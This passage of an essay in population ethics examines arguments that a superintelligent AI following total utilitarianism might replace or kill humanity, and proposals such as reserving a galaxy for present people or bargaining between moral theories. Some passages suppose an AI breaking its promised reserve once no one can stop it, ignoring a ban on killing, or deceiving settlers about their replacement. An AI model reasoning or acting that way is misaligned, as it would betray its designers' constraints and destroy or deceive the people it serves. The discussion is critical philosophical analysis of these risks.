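This changes premise 3. Gains still add up, but each further gain to a group that already has a great deal counts for less. Suppose super-beneficiaries are a thousand times as efficient as humans. The best plan then gives humans about 0.1 percent of all resources if *g* is the square root, and half if *g* is the logarithm.

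The result is extremely sensitive to *g*. If *g* raised welfare to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5 (the square root), humans would get one part in 10²⁷. If there are 10²² stars within reach, that is a hundred-thousandth of one star's energy, though still about 20,000 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. With the power 0.95, they would get some four billionths of a watt. Hong doesn't claim to know the right function, so his theory shows only that a welfare-counting AI could spare humanity.

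Hong also has to say which groups matter. His theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each person is a separate group, and the total view or something like it if everyone belongs to one group. Splitting a group can raise the calculated value, because the two halves together count for more than the undivided group. An AI might therefore appear to improve the world by oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group. To prevent this, Hong treats worlds with different groups as incomparable, and he accepts that creating a group through oppression would then not make the world worse either.

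In another of his cases, the AI can either double the welfare of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living or add one person with an acceptable life to a tiny royal family. If the population is large enough, its combined welfare exceeds the royal family's, and the theory can favour adding the person to the royal family. Hong thinks this result may be worth accepting for the sake of human survival.

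A more direct problem for present people is that the theory, as stated, protects humanity as a whole and not its current members. The AI could raise the group's welfare by letting everyone now alive die and spending humanity's share on a new population of happier humans.

### Replacement without killing

Shiller argues for ending the human species without doing anyone much harm. He assumes that artificial minds could have everything that matters in human minds, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that their designers could leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can fulfil.

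Most people think it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even when our choice also determines who is born. Shiller argues that we can't clearly separate the duty to avoid such harm from a duty to benefit future generations greatly at a small sacrifice to ourselves. He concludes that once artificial beings could live much better lives on the same resources, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them. He excludes force and suicide; people could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, adds that creating such beings could make present lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours.

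Rights against being killed don't apply to this proposal. Shiller also relies on a weaker claim than premise 2, that the next generation should be the happier of two possible ones. That makes his case harder to reject than the case for sacrifice. Anyone who wants to conserve the environment for people not yet born already accepts much of it.

Shiller considers improving humans with technology instead, but thinks starting afresh would probably be easier, and human bodies would still need food and space. Some people value humanity for the sake of diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more diverse, and that a small number of humans would be enough. The weakest step in his argument is the claim that extinction would do present people little harm. Many of them want children or care whether humanity continues. Shiller regards attachment to one's own species as a bias, like attachment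 to one's own race, but a wish to have children isn't obviously a bias, and he allows that a right to reproduce may let people refuse replacement.

A peaceful replacement would also be slow if the AI had already ended ageing. At a yearly death rate of 1 in 1,400, the last of eight billion people would not die for over 30,000 years. An AI that followed the total view would therefore not choose Shiller's method if killing were faster and just as safe.

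### Would a utilitarian really do it?

Negative utilitarianism holds that the only thing we should do is minimize suffering. Its critics object that this would make it right to kill everyone painlessly, and many of them prefer traditional utilitarianism, which also counts happiness. Knutsson replies that the traditional theory has the same defect. In one of his cases, the world has become a paradise with no suffering, and someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more welfare in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to do so.

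One of the three utilitarian replies Knutsson examines is that replacement would not be so terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of a sky full of blissful robots taking our place, though as far as Knutsson knows he has not endorsed killing anyone to bring this about. Knutsson answers that killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots a murderer, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, and that killing to create extra happiness can't be excused in this way.

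Utilitarians can also reply that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. Someone who plans it will probably fail, and will lose others' cooperation. These reasons mostly don't apply to an AI that controls all resources, because it needs nobody's cooperation and has nobody to fear. Knutsson limits his comparison to individuals, and notes that it would look quite different if the agent were a world government.

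He also reports a stranger argument, based on the possibility that a very large universe contains many similar agents. An AI that kills its makers would then gain evidence that the others will act in ways it dislikes. But an AI that holds the total view would have no reason to dislike what the others do if they also hold that view and replace their makers with happier beings.

The third reply is that utilitarians should follow strict rules against killing, because people who calculate case by case make disastrous mistakes. Knutsson objects that the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, and that calculation seems most appropriate when the stakes are enormous. One participant in the forum discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* similarly claims that even fully convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance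 not to replace people. Knutsson responds with the case of a totalitarian leader who dominates the Earth and could replace everyone except perhaps a few allies.

This reply is stronger for an AI than for a dictator, because an AI's designers choose its goals before it has any power. Even designers who accept the total view could reasonably forbid the AI to kill, because it might be wrong about which beings are conscious, and they could not correct that mistake once they were dead. The ban would only work if the AI obeyed it when its own calculations favoured killing, so the designers would in practice be building an AI that rejects premise 4.

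### Consent and uploading

Someone who willingly gives up her life for the settlers has waived her right not to be killed. Knutsson discusses a case in which almost all humans are utilitarians when the technology for replacement appears. Their consent would remove much of the objection to replacing them, but not the objection to replacing the few who refuse, young children, or other animals. An AI that controls all resources could also make refusal so unpleasant that agreement would hardly be voluntary.

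On the total view, the AI also has no reason to wait for people to say whether they consent to being replaced, because the delay would prevent more lives than the killing would end. Consent therefore matters only if the AI gives it weight apart from welfare.

Uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, could greatly reduce the conflict. If an upload is the same person as the original, the AI could upload everyone and then take the Earth apart without killing anybody. By Bostrom's figures, eight billion uploads would need less than a five-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on the planet. That energy could still run happier minds, so an AI that accepts the total view would have a reason to delete or redesign the uploads.

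If the upload is only a copy, the AI has killed someone and created a person with her memories. No simple test could settle which has happened, because the upload would remember being her and feel that she had survived either way. Forced uploading would therefore risk everyone's life. Because such cases blur the difference between preserving humanity and replacing it, Baum and Owe set them aside.

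### Sacrificing each generation for the next

The same argument could also be used against the settlers. Once they have filled the nearest stars, they too will be living on resources that the AI could use to reach more distant stars sooner. One reader of the LessWrong essay objected that a planner who always sacrifices the present for a greater future never gets any of those futures. The essay's author replied that the reachable universe is finite, so there is a last future to save for, and that people would probably have time to enjoy the gains between opportunities for sacrifice.

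A rough calculation supports this answer. Suppose the settled region is a sphere whose radius grows by one light year each year until expansion ends in year *T*. In year *t*, the AI could kill everyone in the region and so bring all later expansion forward by a year. Each victim would lose 1,400 years of life, which nobody else would get to live. The total loss is 1,400 × *t*³, and the gain is about *T*³ − *t*³, the sum of the extra volume settled in each later year. Both figures omit the same constant factor, and their unit is the number of life-years that one cubic light year supports in a year. On the total view, killing everyone is worthwhile only if *t* is less than about *T*/11.

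After that, so many people are alive that no later gain can make up for killing them. Less than a hundredth of a percent of all life-years fall in the dangerous period before then, so the planner does reach the future it was saving for. But if expansion takes ten billion years, that period lasts almost 900 million, and people living then would have no more protection than people on Earth. In practice the AI could rarely gain by killing people, because killing people at home doesn't help probes that are already far away.

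If the future were endless, the objection would be much stronger. The AI would face the same problem as a planner who does not discount the future and can always improve a savings plan by saving more.

In a finite universe, the settlers could also be replaced by better designs. If the AI invents a mind that gets 1 percent more welfare from the same energy, and can replace the settlers with such minds without losing time, the total view requires it to do so. The replacements would stop only when no better design was possible. Settlers who knew this might live in fear, which would lower their welfare, but the AI could avoid that loss by deceiving them or by creating beings who do not mind being killed.

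## Reserving a small share of the universe for existing people

The case for replacing people assumes that the AI will use everything it controls for one purpose. It could instead leave present people a small region and give the rest to beings who would fare better. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the region could be the Milky Way. Humans and animals could live there, in civilizations lasting billions of years, while the AI turned every other galaxy it could reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

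### Doing what is right, or only what is permitted

Bostrom proposes the reserve while discussing whether designers should let a superintelligence work out ethics for itself. Past generations were confident of moral beliefs that now seem appalling, and ours may be equally wrong, so he is reluctant to fix an AI's values to present convictions. The designers could instead tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and rely on its greater intelligence to find out what that is. As Katja Grace (2015) notes in *Superintelligence 24*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, this assumes that there are moral truths to find. The designers could give the AI other instructions in case it finds none.

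Suppose the AI discovers that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It would then convert everything into hedonium. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

Bostrom also considers a weaker instruction, under which the AI would rule out anything morally impermissible and then choose the remaining action that humanity would prefer if people knew more and had thought for longer. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this idealized preference humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, many plans are permissible and people can have the one they like best. If only the best action is permissible, the weaker instruction gives the same result as the stronger one, and people die.

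Neither instruction therefore guarantees a reserve. Someone would have to ask for one, knowing that it might be morally wrong, and Bostrom is inclined to do so. He accepts that this means not always putting morality first, but he thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight, because the AI could still do almost as much good with the rest of the universe.

Grace doubts that designers need to commit to morality in advance. If people care about doing what is right, an AI that follows their considered wishes will investigate what is right. It would then give morality as much weight as people would want after reflection, and keep a galaxy for them if they still wanted one.

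### Whether the fraction matters

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the words "almost as much". He imagines Bostrom writing the last line of the AI's program and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. Both options have the same outcome outside the Milky Way, so what happens there seems irrelevant to the choice. In his illustration, the reserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived, which would make choosing it a far greater wrong than anything ever done on Earth. He compares excusing this loss as a small fraction of the total to excusing a murder because 7 billion other people are still alive.

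Häggström admits that he shares the preference for a reserve. He denies only that someone with this preference gives great weight to morality. He is right on the total view, because it requires the AI to compare amounts of welfare.

A participant in the discussion of Grace's summary answered that people may be more likely to create a safe superintelligence if it will let them keep something. This reply makes the fraction relevant after all. Suppose the AI will settle the universe with probability *p* if its makers promise people nothing, and with probability *q* if they promise people a share *f*. Even if the total view gave the reserve itself no value, the promise would be worth making when

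*q* × (1 − *f*) > *p*.

Ord counts 20 billion galaxies within reach, so a promise to reserve one for existing people has to raise the project's probability of success by only about one part in 20 billion to be worthwhile. People who expected to be killed would presumably fight the project, so a total utilitarian should gladly give up a galaxy to win their support. Bostrom likewise says that it can be morally better to promote a near-ideal proposal than an ideal one that nobody will carry out.

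But this reason disappears once the AI is in control, because nobody can stop the settlement any more. An AI that held the total view would then gain by breaking the promise, so the designers would have to make the reserve part of the AI's goals.

### Minds that do more with less

The case against the reserve is stronger the better other minds could use those resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes nine ways a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", the paper's replacement for the philosopher Robert Nozick's term "utility monster".

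Some of the nine concern the resources needed to support a mind. Digital minds need no housing, transport or medicine, and software can be copied quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, as in one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, it would support 120 times as much life. Computer hardware also switches millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

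Engineered minds could also be happier than human ones. Boredom and tolerance make human pleasures fade, and designers could leave them out. They might also create pleasures more intense than any a human can feel. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating can improve them nearly as much, so natural selection favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure. An engineered mind could feel pleasure as intense as the worst human suffering.

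If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the designers could create minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. If it consists in goods like knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of these than humans do. The best size for a mind is also unlikely to be exactly human. If a mind's welfare grows faster than the resources needed to build it, a few giant minds would be best, and if it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny ones would be.

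Some of these arguments are weaker than others. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that easy copying shows only that digital minds may become numerous, not that they use resources more efficiently. The post also suggests that the most intense pleasure may be the same for every conscious mind, and that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. But only one of the arguments needs to hold, and the argument that digital minds need few resources to live would be enough if they are conscious at all.

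Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies.

| Policy | Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get | Value on the total view | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | nothing | very low | 100% |
| B | nothing | 100% | 100% | none |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | about 99.99% | perhaps over 90% |

Policy C is nearly the best outcome by either standard, so they think people should try to make it more likely and both A and B less likely. It would also be a hedge for anyone unsure which standard is correct. The 99.99 percent is simple arithmetic, but the figure for humans assumes that people have little use for more than a ten-thousandth of everything.

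### Preserving the Earth and transforming the rest

Baum and Owe call their version the Earth-Cosmos Binary. The AI would preserve the Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other life, and rearrange everything else within reach to produce as much moral value as possible. The plan leaves open where to put the boundary, what kind of value to maximize outside it, and what to do inside it. Bostrom's reserve is one example of such a plan, in which the boundary is the edge of the Milky Way, the AI would maximize pleasure outside it, and civilizations would flourish inside it.

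Baum and Owe mainly argue that neither side has to sacrifice much. Humanity has sent only five probes out of the Solar System, so a boundary there would hardly change life on Earth. They also suggest that the split might be the best possible outcome, not just a good compromise. Preserving things as they are may have some value, and that value may be greatest on a planet full of life. If so, preservation could be worth more than transformation on Earth but nowhere else.

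The plan also limits the damage if people choose the wrong thing to maximize. If they told an AI to maximize happiness and it covered the cosmos with smiley faces, at least the Earth would still have some value. But as Baum and Owe acknowledge, some failures would also destroy the boundary between the two regions. This is a serious worry when the same AI runs both.

A total utilitarian will ask why the AI should stop at the boundary. Baum and Owe have some sympathy with this objection and say they cannot definitively reject it. They are more confident in rejecting the opposite view, that natural processes are valuable in themselves and the AI should leave the whole cosmos alone. They think that because turning the Earth into a dead planet would be terrible, turning dead planets into something like the Earth must be good. They also reject letting the new beings live alongside people. The new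 beings might help people, or enjoy having them as pets, but the Earth would no longer be preserved.

One of their variants helps with the problem, described in the previous section, that the total view requires the AI to keep replacing settlers with better designs. If the AI discovers a better design, it could leave the settled region alone and use the new design only beyond a second boundary. After many discoveries, the universe would consist of rings around the Earth, each happier than the one inside it. In another variant, factions that disagree about ethics each get a slice of the outer region. Baum and Owe also consider having the AI create preserves around any inhabited planets it finds, and possibly adopt another civilization's values if those turn out to be better than ours.

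Giving people separate regions satisfies only those who care mainly about what happens in their own. Another participant in the discussion led by Grace observed that someone who wants as little suffering as possible will object to a society built on noble struggle, whichever galaxy it is in. Shulman and Bostrom would therefore include measures against creating extremely bad lives, even if those measures left humans somewhat worse off.

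### What each side gives up

The table gives the losses for reserves of several sizes. It uses Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies and assumes they contain 10²² stars, the middle of his range. Eight billion people share each reserve equally. If they shared the whole reachable universe, each person would have two and a half galaxies.

| Reserve | Settlers' loss | Delay that would lose as much | Each person's share | People's loss, logarithmic welfare | People's loss, power of 0.74 |
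|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solar system | one part in 10²² | under a thousandth of a second | an eight-billionth of a star | 60% | almost everything |
| One galaxy | one part in 20 billion | 4 months | about 60 stars | 28% | almost everything |
| 0.01% of the total | 0.01% | 500,000 years | 125 million stars | 11% | 99.9% |
| 1% of the total | 1% | 50 million years | 12.5 billion stars | 5% | 97% |

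The last two columns compare the reserve with having everything, under two assumptions about how much people gain from resources. Under the first assumption, each doubling of a person's energy supply adds the same amount of welfare, and life becomes worth living at 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses. A reserve of 0.01 percent then gives people 89 percent of the welfare they could get from the whole reachable universe. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* gives almost exactly the same figure, which is therefore reasonable if welfare is logarithmic. Under the second assumption, welfare has a ceiling that people can reach with ordinary wealth, so even the Solar System would give them practically everything they could want.

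The final column uses the curve from Bostrom's model of when to launch a superintelligence, in which the value of a life rises as its length to the power of 0.74. If length of life is proportional to energy, a reserve of 0.01 percent gives people only about a thousandth of the maximum value they could have.

Even the smallest reserve is generous by today's standards. One person's share, an eight-billionth of the Sun's output, is about 2,500 times as much energy as all of humanity now uses. On the logarithmic scale, a person with today's average energy supply has about 4 percent of the maximum, and a share of the Solar System would raise that to 40 percent.

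These reserves are small only if the AI can settle distant galaxies and cares about them. If probes cannot travel between groups of galaxies, the Milky Way is a large part of everything the AI will ever have. The Milky Way also holds nearly all the value for an AI that discounts the future at 1 percent a year, because almost all of that value lies within a thousand light years. If such an AI settled the surrounding stars at nearly the speed of light, the Solar System would still be only about a hundred-thousandth of the total discounted value. Present people could therefore ask for the Solar System without knowing exactly what the AI values or how far it can travel, unless leaving the Solar System turns out to be impossible.

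On the total view, giving up one galaxy means giving up room for 5 × 10²¹ people, by Bostrom's biological estimate. But if humans fill the reserved galaxy with happy descendants, the loss is only the difference between the descendants' welfare and that of the beings who could have lived there instead.

### The cost of sparing the Earth at the start

Distant galaxies are useless to people if the AI first takes the Earth apart so that its probes can leave sooner. *But why would the AI kill us*, an online discussion, gives the example of living things, which the AI could burn as fuel. Its author recalls an estimate that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area.

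By that estimate, burning all life on Earth would release at most about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. An AI with no other energy source might launch its probes ten days sooner by doing this, and so reach less than a tenth of an additional galaxy. Once it had collectors around the Sun, it could gather the same energy in less than a thousandth of a second.

Leaving the Earth the half a billionth of the Sun's output that reaches it would lengthen any launch programme powered by the Sun by the same fraction. The slowest programme that Armstrong and Sandberg consider takes 11,400 years to power, and it would finish less than three minutes later.

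The AI gives up more if it has to share the resources it starts growing with. Suppose its industry doubles every year and it leaves people 99.9 percent of the resources it could use at the start. It then has a thousandth of those resources and needs about ten extra doublings, or ten years, to catch up. About 30 galaxies move out of reach in that time. Looking after people at the beginning could therefore lose the AI 30 times as many galaxies as leaving them the Milky Way for ever, though this is still only about two billionths of the galaxies it could reach.

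The AI can avoid most of this delay by starting on Mercury, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, because it then needs very little from Earth after delivering the first machines. If its first factories on Earth need a few months of electricity and metal that people also need, the delay is a few months.

The location of the reserve's boundary also matters more at the start than later. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light years, and that the next star is about 4.25 light years away. If the reserve covered the whole Solar System from the first day, the AI would have to carry its industry to that star before it could grow. At half the speed of light, the journey alone would take eight and a half years, during which about 25 galaxies would go out of reach. Reserving the whole Milky Way from the first day would be far worse, since the AI would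 have to reach another galaxy before it could grow. Letting the AI use Mercury before the rule took effect would sacrifice much less.

An AI that followed only the total view would still burn the biosphere, even to settle space a tenth of a second sooner. But designers who want both a large settlement and a future for people alive now can spare the Earth with a delay of a few years at most.

### How much can one person use?

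It is harder to assess whether existing people would be content with a small share. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom suggested that the returns from longer lives and greater mental powers might not diminish sharply. If so, people alive now could make good use of billions of subjective years, and a ten-thousandth of the universe would not satisfy them.

The forum post on digital minds points out the tension between that passage and policy C, and objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain where their 90 percent figure comes from. It does not accuse Bostrom of contradicting himself, because he states both claims tentatively.

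One way a person could use a galaxy is to upload herself and run her mind faster. Shulman and Bostrom think this would give almost proportional returns at first, but there are physical limits to speed. By Bostrom's figures for computing, a mind running a million times faster than a brain needs 10²³ operations a second. Her share of the Solar System, an eight-billionth of one star's computing power, is about 10³² operations a second, so she would use only a billionth of it.

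She could save the rest of her energy, and her life would lengthen in proportion to her savings. Her lifespan has no obvious limit except the energy supply, so her demand for resources is limited only if the value of extra years declines.

She could also enlarge her mind. There may be no limit to this either, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind might destroy the person's identity or features of human nature that she values. A being with the memory of a trillion lives and the intellect of a whole civilization might not be the same person who asked for the galaxy. Someone who wants to remain recognizably herself can therefore use only a limited amount of resources.

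Whether policy C is a good bargain for people also depends on the alternatives. Suppose they can either accept 0.01 percent or gamble on getting everything, with death if they lose. If the small share is worth 90 percent as much to them as everything, they should gamble only if their chance of winning exceeds 90 percent. If it is worth only a thousandth as much, any chance above one in a thousand is enough. Probably few people would give up 125 million stars each for a chance that small. This suggests that the value people get from additional resources diminishes sharply, though nobody has lived long enough to test it.

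### Children and copies

A population that keeps growing will eventually need more than any fixed reserve, even if each person's needs are limited. On Bostrom's biological estimate, eight billion people whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year would fill the Milky Way in about 2,700 years and the whole reachable universe in about 5,100, so a larger reserve would postpone the problem only slightly. Crowding would begin even sooner, because the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across and people could not spread through it that quickly.

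If the AI had ended ageing and the death rate were 1 in 1,400 a year, a population held at eight billion could have only about 5.7 million births a year, compared with well over 100 million now. Such strict limits on reproduction would be a real loss to people who want children, and the table leaves out that loss.

Copying makes the problem more urgent, especially if people in the reserve upload themselves. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect any society with such machines to restrict their use, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to pay in advance for each child's needs. Someone who made a thousand copies of herself might have to share one vote with all of them. They argue that if rules like these would be fair to humans, similar rules may be fair to digital minds.

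Without a limit on the number of people, an equal income for everyone would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. The forum post replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments, since many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't receive. This would justify paying humans more to meet the same needs, but it does not limit the number of people with needs.

A controlling AI could instead divide the reserve among present people once and for all, and let them provide for their descendants. By Bostrom's estimate, a person with 60 stars could support 600 billion people. She could choose between living longer and having more descendants without reducing her neighbours' shares. This would eventually be unfair to children whose ancestors had large families, so the AI might still need to limit births.

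### Who can agree to the split

Everyone on Earth might accept a reserve to avoid fighting over what to do with the cosmos, and Baum and Owe think a voluntary agreement has some moral value because it is voluntary. But they point out that most of those affected can't take part. Animals can't negotiate, and the settlers don't exist yet. Somebody could represent them, but the decision also determines which settlers will ever exist.

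A representative of the settlers would not know what to ask for without resolving a dispute in population ethics over whether possible people have a claim to be created. If they do, she should object to every star in the reserve. Otherwise, she should care only that the people the AI does create have good lives, not about the size of the reserve.

The settlers will vastly outnumber humans, and by ordinary democratic principles they could vote to take the reserve. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. They compare this with how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

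Designing people to approve of a bargain seems troubling, just as it would be troubling for parents to engineer their children's opinions. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave the matter to nature. A well-designed mind might also have no buried desires that conflict with the ones it was given. These points make the practice less objectionable, but the settlers' approval would still not be evidence that the split is fair, because the same methods could produce minds that approved of slavery.

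Humans could instead argue that people may favour their own community, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. They add that the principle of favouring one's community would also cover digital assistants and colleagues, who may be closer to us than human strangers on the other side of the world.

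The split is easier to defend if no settler lacks anything because of it. The AI decides how many settlers to create, so it can limit their number to what the other galaxies will comfortably support. The reserve then reduces the number of settlers without depriving any who exist.

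## Splitting resources between moral theories, or postponing the choice

An AI could also divide resources because of moral uncertainty, meaning that it does not know which view of population ethics is correct. It might think the person-affecting view has a 60 percent chance of being right and the total view a 40 percent chance. More facts would not remove this uncertainty, since the AI could know exactly how many happy settlers a plan would create and still not know whether creating them does any good.

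The AI can leave the whole reachable universe to present people, use everything for settlers and let present people die, or reserve 0.01 percent for present people and give settlers the rest. The table shows how each plan scores on each view, from about 0 for the worst of the three to 100 for the best. The score of 90 is approximate and assumes that people's welfare rises with the logarithm of their resources.

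| Plan | Person-affecting view (60%) | Total view (40%) | Average weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for present people | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Everything for settlers | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Divide | 90 | 99.99 | 94 |

### Following the likelier theory

The simplest procedure is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls this My Favourite Theory. Under this procedure, the AI leaves everything to present people, which gains 10 points on the favoured theory but is the worst possible plan on the other.

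The result also depends on how the AI counts theories. Person-affecting views come in several versions, which disagree, for example, about miserable new lives. If the AI gives two such versions 30 percent each, the total view becomes its favourite with 40 percent. The AI would then let everyone die, even though it still sees a 60 percent chance that this is the worst of the three plans.

The AI could avoid this by choosing the plan that is most likely to be permissible. Both person-affecting versions would then count in favour of leaving everything to present people. But if each theory permits only its own best plan, the AI would never divide the resources, because no theory ranks dividing them first. Newberry and Ord object that this procedure ignores how much is at stake on each theory.

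### Averaging, and the choice of units

Expected value takes the stakes into account. For each plan, the AI multiplies the plan's value on each theory by its credence in that theory and adds up the results, as in the last column of the table. Dividing the resources scores much higher there than the other plans, but only because the scoring gives the gap between the best and worst plans equal weight on both theories.

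Suppose the AI counts years of life instead, and a year is worth the same on either view. With 10²² stars in reach and Bostrom's figure of ten billion people per star, the reserve could hold 10²⁸ settlers, who would together live 10²⁸ years in a single year. If each present person could have lived another 1,400 years, their deaths would lose about 10¹³ years in total. The AI should therefore take the reserve from present people if its credence in the total view is above about one in a thousand trillion, so it would make the same choice at 4 percent as at 40 percent.

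Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that averaging over moral theories inherits this problem from ordinary expected value, which can let tiny probabilities of vast value decide everything. The total view dominates less if present people can make good use of galaxies. The AI would leave them everything unless settlers were more than two and a half times as efficient as they are at turning resources into welfare.

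Neither theory determines how its units compare with the other's. Life-years seem a natural common measure, because both theories value an extra year for a present person and disagree only about adding people. But multiplying every value on the total view by a million would change the average across the two theories without changing any choice a total utilitarian makes. Someone who became convinced of the person-affecting view might also decide that each present life matters far more than she thought when she counted it as one among 10³².

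The research organisation Forethought compares several ways of setting a common scale. The method in the table, which fixes the best and worst outcomes, makes a view's weight depend on the size of the universe. *No Easy Eutopia* points out that astronomers discovered around the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Forethought calls it absurd that, under this method, someone who learned of the discovery should have given unlimited views of value less than a billionth of their former weight when comparing the same small-scale options.

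Another method scales the theories so that the values they assign typically vary by the same amount. A third compares the theories in pairs to find judgements they share. Forethought tests these methods on a choice between two gambles. The cautious one offers a 90 percent chance of a very good society confined to the Solar System, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious one offers a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia. With equal credence in three kinds of utilitarianism, the ambitious gamble is far worse than extinction if the values of extinction and the best future are fixed, nearly equal to the cautious gamble if the variation is equalized, and much better than the cautious gamble if the theories are compared in pairs. The designers' choice of scale can therefore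 matter more than the credences.

### Delegates who bargain

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a moral parliament, based on work with Ord, that needs no common scale for the theories. The AI imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the AI's credence in it, so here the person-affecting view has 60 and the total view has 40. The delegates bargain, then vote.

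Under simple majority voting, the 60 person-affecting delegates would always win. Newberry and Ord therefore let the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, in which each plan's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the AI then takes the plan with the most votes. Without a deal, the person-affecting delegates expect 60 points (a 60 percent chance of 100) and the others expect 40. Dividing the resources gives them 90 and 99.99 points respectively, which is better for both sides, so all 100 delegates should vote for it.

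The parliament also accepts compromises that averaging rejects. If the only available compromise scored 65 on the person-affecting view and 45 on the total view, its average would be 57. An AI that averaged the table's scores would reject it and leave everything to present people, which averages 60. The delegates would accept the compromise because both sides prefer it to the lottery.

The size of the reserve is still open. If welfare is logarithmic in resources, the person-affecting delegates should accept any reserve of more than about 20 million stars, and the others should be willing to give up as much as 60 percent of the universe. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from economics, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. Under this rule, present people get about 2 percent of the universe, or 400 million galaxies.

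The bargain also depends on which plans the delegates may vote for. The 60 delegates for present people accept so little partly because they fear a 40 percent chance that everyone dies. If the designers ruled out any plan that took the Solar System from present people, the 60 could expect 76 points without a deal and would refuse any reserve smaller than about 30 galaxies. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense to decide which plans go to a vote, but here that choice would itself be a large moral decision.

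Deciding several questions together gives the delegates more to trade. When settlement is otherwise nearly certain, a percentage point of safety is worth about 200 million galaxies on the total view, so that view's delegates might offer much of their territory for a later and safer launch. They could not make that offer if the parliament voted on territory and timing separately. Newberry and Ord warn that separate votes can produce a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series, but that a single vote on everything is too complicated to be practical. An AI might manage a single vote better than a person could. With three or more theories, it is also possible for one majority to prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

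In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) considers a version that gives each theory resources instead of votes, again in proportion to credence. The person-affecting view would start with 12 billion galaxies and the total view with 8 billion, and the two could then trade. Plant reports that Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt analysed internal bargaining mathematically in 2019 and tentatively judged it inferior to the leading alternative.

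### Deals made before learning the size of the universe

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, described an unexpected result of such bargaining in 2014. He imagines Tom, a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve, who cares only about herself and prefers benefits soon. Both think it equally likely that the universe can support 10¹²⁰ computing operations or a number too large to write out. They agree that Tom will give Eve his entire fortune of $1 million if the universe is the smaller one, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger one.

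The deal suits Tom, even though it looks bad for him, because he wants money mainly to help civilization reach a good future, and success would be worth incomparably more in the larger universe. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Delegates in a moral parliament would make similar deals with their votes. The 40 total-view delegates would give up all their votes in the smaller universe for one extra vote in the larger one. The other 60 would accept, because present people need about the same amount in both.

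Dai thought the best current cosmology implied that the universe can support only a finite amount of computation, around the smaller figure. If the delegates had made their deal earlier, 20 billion galaxies would count as a small universe, so the person-affecting view would now hold all 100 votes. Present people would then score 100 and the total view close to 0. Under the Nash bargain, present people would score about 95 and the total view 98.

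Nobody made this deal, so an AI would be bound by it only if it ought to follow the policy it would have chosen before learning the facts. Dai found this conclusion counterintuitive, since he still cared about losing the resources of a finite universe. In his later essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he grants that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument. But an AI that is still unsure about cosmology could actually make the deal, and it would then have a better reason to keep it.

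But if the AI assigns even a very small credence to a universe that supports unlimited computation, the total-view delegates would give up their votes in every finite universe, however large. The total view would then have influence only in a universe that probably doesn't exist. A designer who wanted it to have some influence in finite universes too could limit how many votes the delegates may trade.

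### Does the value of settlement have a ceiling?

Eve is easy to bargain with because she would be content with a limited amount. Settlement might have limited value too. On a bounded view of value, there is a limit to how good any possible future can be. If a few galaxies of happy settlers came close to that limit, the AI could leave the other galaxies to present people and lose little on either view.

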